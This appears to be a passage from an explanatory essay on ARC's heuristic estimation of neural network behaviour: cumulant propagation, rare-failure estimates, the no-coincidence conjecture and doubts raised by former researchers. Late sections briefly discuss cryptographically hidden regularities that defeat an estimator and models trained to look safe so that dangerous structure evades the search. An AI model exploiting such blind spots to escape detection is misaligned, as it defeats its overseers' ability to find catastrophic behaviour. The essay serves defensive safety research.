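The last explanation is a proof, while the two before it only make the result less surprising. To decide when to stop looking for a better explanation, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the circuit. If all the gates were random, the 23 choices would fit the pattern about once in 8.4 million tries. That is 23 bits of selection, equal to the total surprise, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect the best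 explanation to treat its outputs as random.

### An estimate for the largest-number transformer

ARC tried the approach on the kind of transformer for which Gross and colleagues had proved bounds. Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) uses a model that picks the largest of ten different numbers from 1 to 64. The estimate follows roughly the same analysis as the cubic proof, but approximates the error terms that the proof has to bound.

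The program summarises each uncertain quantity as ten averages, one for the lowest tenth of its values, one for the next tenth and so on. To add two quantities, it treats them as independent, forms all 100 possible sums, sorts them and averages them in groups of ten. It also treats the attention a smaller number receives as unrelated to what that number adds to a wrong answer. This is not strictly true, because both depend on the same number, but a proof would have to assume the worst possible relation between them.

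The measure was soft accuracy, the average probability that the model gives to the right answer. The estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. For ten numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed 91.4% on average, but the results are not directly comparable because Gross and colleagues counted right answers, trained different models and allowed repeated numbers.

A nearly perfect model's accuracy is also easy to estimate, since a blind guess of 1 would have been wrong by only 0.0001. A harder test used 100 copies of the model with random noise added to every parameter, which lowered their accuracy by varying amounts. The estimates still followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, and overestimating is the more dangerous error in a safety estimate. Gabriel Wu also strongly suspected that the explanation contained more surprise than ARC's accounting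 allows.

### Competing with random tests

That estimator was built by hand for one kind of model. ARC has since looked for general methods and chosen a stricter test for them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that can be used to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

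The estimate must also be mechanistic, meaning that it is derived from the network's structure. Suppose a simple analysis suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 random inputs tested. Someone relying on those tests would conclude that the average is close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator would correct its estimate only for those 100 inputs until it had a reason to expect the same output elsewhere.

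This restriction can help with rare failures, although it looks perverse. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million tests are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities, whereas observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ tests.

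### Passing averages from layer to layer

ARC's main general method is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which describe how widely quantities vary and how they vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order describe departures from the bell-shaped normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The method has four steps:

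1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, each variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
2. Pass the cumulants through the first table of weights, W. A list of averages μ becomes Wμ, and a table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. This step adds no error.
3. Approximate the activation function by a polynomial suited to the values it is likely to receive, and use that to estimate the cumulants of the outputs. Keep those up to some order K and ignore most of the rest.
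4. Repeat for each layer, and report the average at the end.

A network with one input x shows how including covariance can correct an estimate. Let x follow the standard normal distribution, and let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). Each has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Suppose the output is ReLU(a − b). Since a − b equals x, the true average output is 0.399. Assuming that a and b are independent gives a variance of 0.682 for a − b and an estimate of 0.329 for the average output. But a and b are never positive together, so their covariance is −0.159. Including it raises the variance to 1 and corrects the estimate to 0.399.

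Covariances are not enough to calculate the average of the output ReLU(a + b) accurately. The sum a + b is the absolute value of x, so it is never negative and the output's true average is 0.798. A method that stops at second order estimates 0.824 because it treats a + b as normally distributed, which allows some negative values. Adding the third-order cumulant lowers the estimate to about 0.802.

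The number of cumulants grows quickly with the order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, about 33,000 distinct variances and covariances, and nearly three million third-order cumulants. A higher K therefore takes much more computation, and is worthwhile only if it adds enough accuracy.

### What the method achieved on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) tested this method on fully connected ReLU networks with random weights. In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as random sampling. With four layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the method was less efficient than sampling when it included fourth-order cumulants, the highest order tested.

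The method works well in wide random networks because different neurons are only weakly related. Their covariances are typically around 1/√n for a width of n, or about 0.06 for 256 neurons, and more complicated relations matter even less. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, their method needs about n times less computation than sampling if the required accuracy is high enough. The theorem concerns the average error over random draws of the weights, so it gives no guarantee for any particular network.

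Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. With K = 4 and the width fixed, going from two layers to eight would multiply this bound by 256. Greater width should restore the advantage.

The rare-event experiments used networks with four hidden layers and estimated how often a value in the last one exceeded a high threshold. With the same computation, sampling could run each network about 5,700 times, so it would usually miss an event with a probability much below 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% for events 100 times rarer than that (about 1 in 570,000), and it remained better than all the alternatives tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. By the 3/N rule, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 570,000 by testing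 would take about 1.7 million tests without a failure.

ARC then offered prizes for better methods. In the first main phase of the contest, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and a participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, listed methods of this type as "closed as a competitor". The networks in the second phase were 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). This lowered L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, and at least one participant went back to third-order cumulant propagation, which is only weak evidence for the conjecture.

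### Trained networks, even tiny ones

Trained networks remain the main challenge and, unlike random networks, have behaviour that people need to explain. Training can create strong relations among many neurons at once, so the low-order cumulants may no longer be the largest. For this reason, ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work even for a network with one hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, the strategy Tao describes for the primes, but they leave this to future work.

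ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, shows how far there is to go. One family of networks has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail has ten parameters and receives two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the input is in. In four regions, any difference between a₀ and a₁ favours the right answer. In the other two, they have to be almost equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2,048. From this explanation, which takes about 40 bits, ARC estimates an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

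ARC believes it more or less understands a 32-parameter network that handles lists of three numbers. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the network's 16 hidden neurons approximately compute, but most of the other eleven have too many strong connections for the same analysis. ARC would consider an estimate that matched random testing on this network "a major research breakthrough".

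This network is far smaller than a language model with billions of parameters. Gross and colleagues proved useful bounds for larger networks, though those had a simpler design and were easier to understand. So far, ARC's alternative has not scaled better than proof for trained networks. The case for it rests on the results for random networks and on the expectation that someone can extend them.

### Does every coincidence have a reason?

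ARC also relies on the belief that trained networks have explanations. This belief comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be an argument that makes this unsurprising, even if nobody could turn it into a proof. A trained network's success is also far too unlikely to be luck, so by the same reasoning it should have an explanation.

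ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits and whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random function, each of them would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output ending in ten zeros, and the chance that none did would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

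Some circuits have this property, such as one that flips every bit. ARC conjectures that a single fast checking program can recognise all of them, given a hint that describes the circuit's structure. The program must accept some hint of reasonable length for every circuit with the property, but no such hint for 99% of random circuits.

The 99% matters because with 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. ARC's version allows the checker to accept some circuits that don't have the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible structure. The scrambled part then has only 2ⁿ relevant inputs, and the chance that none of them gives n zeros is about 37%. Some such circuits have the property by chance, with no further structure to explain it, so the checker has to accept "the first n bits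 don't change" as a hint. It will then also accept similar circuits without the property.

It is unclear whether the conjecture is true. According to *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself under a plausible assumption. ARC thinks that even if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

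In 2025 John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson proposed replacing the circuits in the conjecture with wide random neural networks. Judging what counts as a coincidence requires networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Ordinary ReLU networks don't have this property, because ReLU never outputs a negative number. Two unrelated inputs lead to outputs with a correlation of about 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs if the activation function is non-linear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU meets this condition after subtracting the right constant. Their result makes random networks a natural baseline for the conjecture, but does not prove it.

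### Doubts from people who worked at ARC

Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC in 2024 and came away thinking that its central idea was confused. Logic is about what follows from what, while statistics offers simple models that often fit. Arguments about twin primes use both, but Vaintrob saw no reason to expect a single theory that combines them. Chemists and information theorists both study DNA, yet nobody concludes that their fields must be parts of one larger subject. Whether two parts of a circuit are independent is also an ordinary mathematical question that someone would have to settle case by case.

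Vaintrob withdrew the main objection in 2025, after a conversation with Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit always outputs zero because one part tests cases of the Riemann hypothesis and never finds an exception. Explaining why it never finds one requires a theorem. Another part may scramble its inputs so thoroughly that only a statistical description is useful. A full explanation would need both the theorem and the statistical description.

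Vaintrob still expects the approach to fail where cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour. Someone with a secret key could build in a regularity that nobody else can efficiently find, and an estimator would then wrongly presume there is no structure. ARC's answer is to construct the explanation during training, when the process that creates the structure is still visible. This might reveal a trick that training introduced, but it helps less with a finished model from an untrusted developer.

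David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because of doubts about the plan's feasibility. Matolcsi put the full programme's chance of success at about 0%, and reported that colleagues usually said 10% to 20%.

The objection that worried Matolcsi most is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data did, and no analysis of its weights will find a deeper reason. An explanation has to assume some facts of this kind. But an explanation that also assumes the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to is worthless for safety, and Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may assume.

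Deciding where to use computation is another problem. A model may encode that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A program that looks for the best explanation might waste computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that matters for deception. Some mathematical claims may also be exceptions to the no-coincidence principle. Most mathematicians believe the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns tables of +1s and −1s, but Matolcsi and colleagues at ARC could find no simple argument for it.

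ARC at first conceded much of this. One of its researchers agreed that every realistic application would face the problem of unexplained facts, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. In 2026 ARC took a bolder position, aiming to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation and to take only facts about the data as given. For example, it should be possible to work out from two chess programs how much losing a queen lowers one program's chance of winning, more accurately than by using the same amount of computation to play games between them.

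ARC would prefer the simplest facts about the data that account for the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to express, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so a preference for simple facts should rule it out as a starting point. ARC also thinks it no longer has to choose which details to explain. The explanation would be about as large as the network and cover all its learned structure, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by computing for longer.

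These replies answer Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line, at least in outline. ARC acknowledges that the plan has become more ambitious and that the difficulty now comes earlier. But people can test the plan without first resolving the questions about real-world data. The 432-parameter network performs a purely computational task, so by ARC's account it should have a complete explanation, but ARC has not yet found one.

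### What an estimate gives up

A proved bound is correct if its premises are true, though it can be useless, while an estimate can be wrong by any amount. In the example of three conditions with a probability of one in a million each, assuming independence gives a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸. If an unnoticed common cause makes all three occur together, the true rate is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Over a billion uses, the first rate would almost certainly produce no catastrophes, and the second would produce about a thousand. If only the three separate probabilities are known, the lowest upper bound that can be proved is 10⁻⁶, which holds in both cases.

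Random testing also has the advantage that, under the usual assumptions about the tests, its 3/N limit holds however the network works inside. An estimate that assumes independence has no comparable margin of error, because nobody knows how much structure has gone unnoticed. ARC's theorems about random networks limit the error only on average over random choices of the weights.

ARC hopes to make up for this by searching thoroughly for structure, which is how people came to trust hash functions. Such a search provides reasonable evidence if it would probably have found a dangerous relation. The evidence is weaker if training has rewarded a model for looking safe, because the relations that remain may be the ones the search is worst at finding.

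Even a perfectly accurate estimate of a model's average behavior would not show that the model is safe on every input, and neither would a proof of that average. ARC plans to search for the distribution on which catastrophes are most likely and train the model to avoid them there. A failure outside all the distributions considered could still go unnoticed.

An estimate can be wrong and still be more useful than a bound. When Gross and colleagues treated the leftover in their transformer as random, their estimate was about 30% too low, but it correctly implied that the leftover was too small to matter, which their loosest bounds could not show.
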